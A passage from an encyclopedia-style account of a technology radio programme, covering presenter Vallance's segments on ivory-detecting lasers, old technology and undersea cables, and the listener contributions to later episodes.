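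In 2024, Vallance presented items on lasers that can tell mammoth ivory from elephant ivory, and on a small town in North Carolina whose minerals the technology industry depends on. When Japan stopped using floppy disks for official business, he looked for other old technology with a future and found magnetic tape and a clockwork planetary rover. His second credited episode was about repairing undersea cables. He had investigated rumours about broken cables on the iPM blog in 2008, but the credit doesn't show that the episode was his idea.

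Listeners still supply some of the material, much as they did at iPM. In the 27 October episode, following Rahman-Jones's special, the director of the centre that runs the national supercomputer took listeners' questions about it. Listeners also contribute to McCallum's episodes. In March 2026, after an item about a woman who had recovered her voice with the help of AI, a listener wrote in about hearing his father's voice for the first time in 50 years. In Vallance's episode of 10 November, a listener described working as a moderator for a pornography service, more than four years after the Facebook moderator spoke to Vallance about the war in Ukraine.
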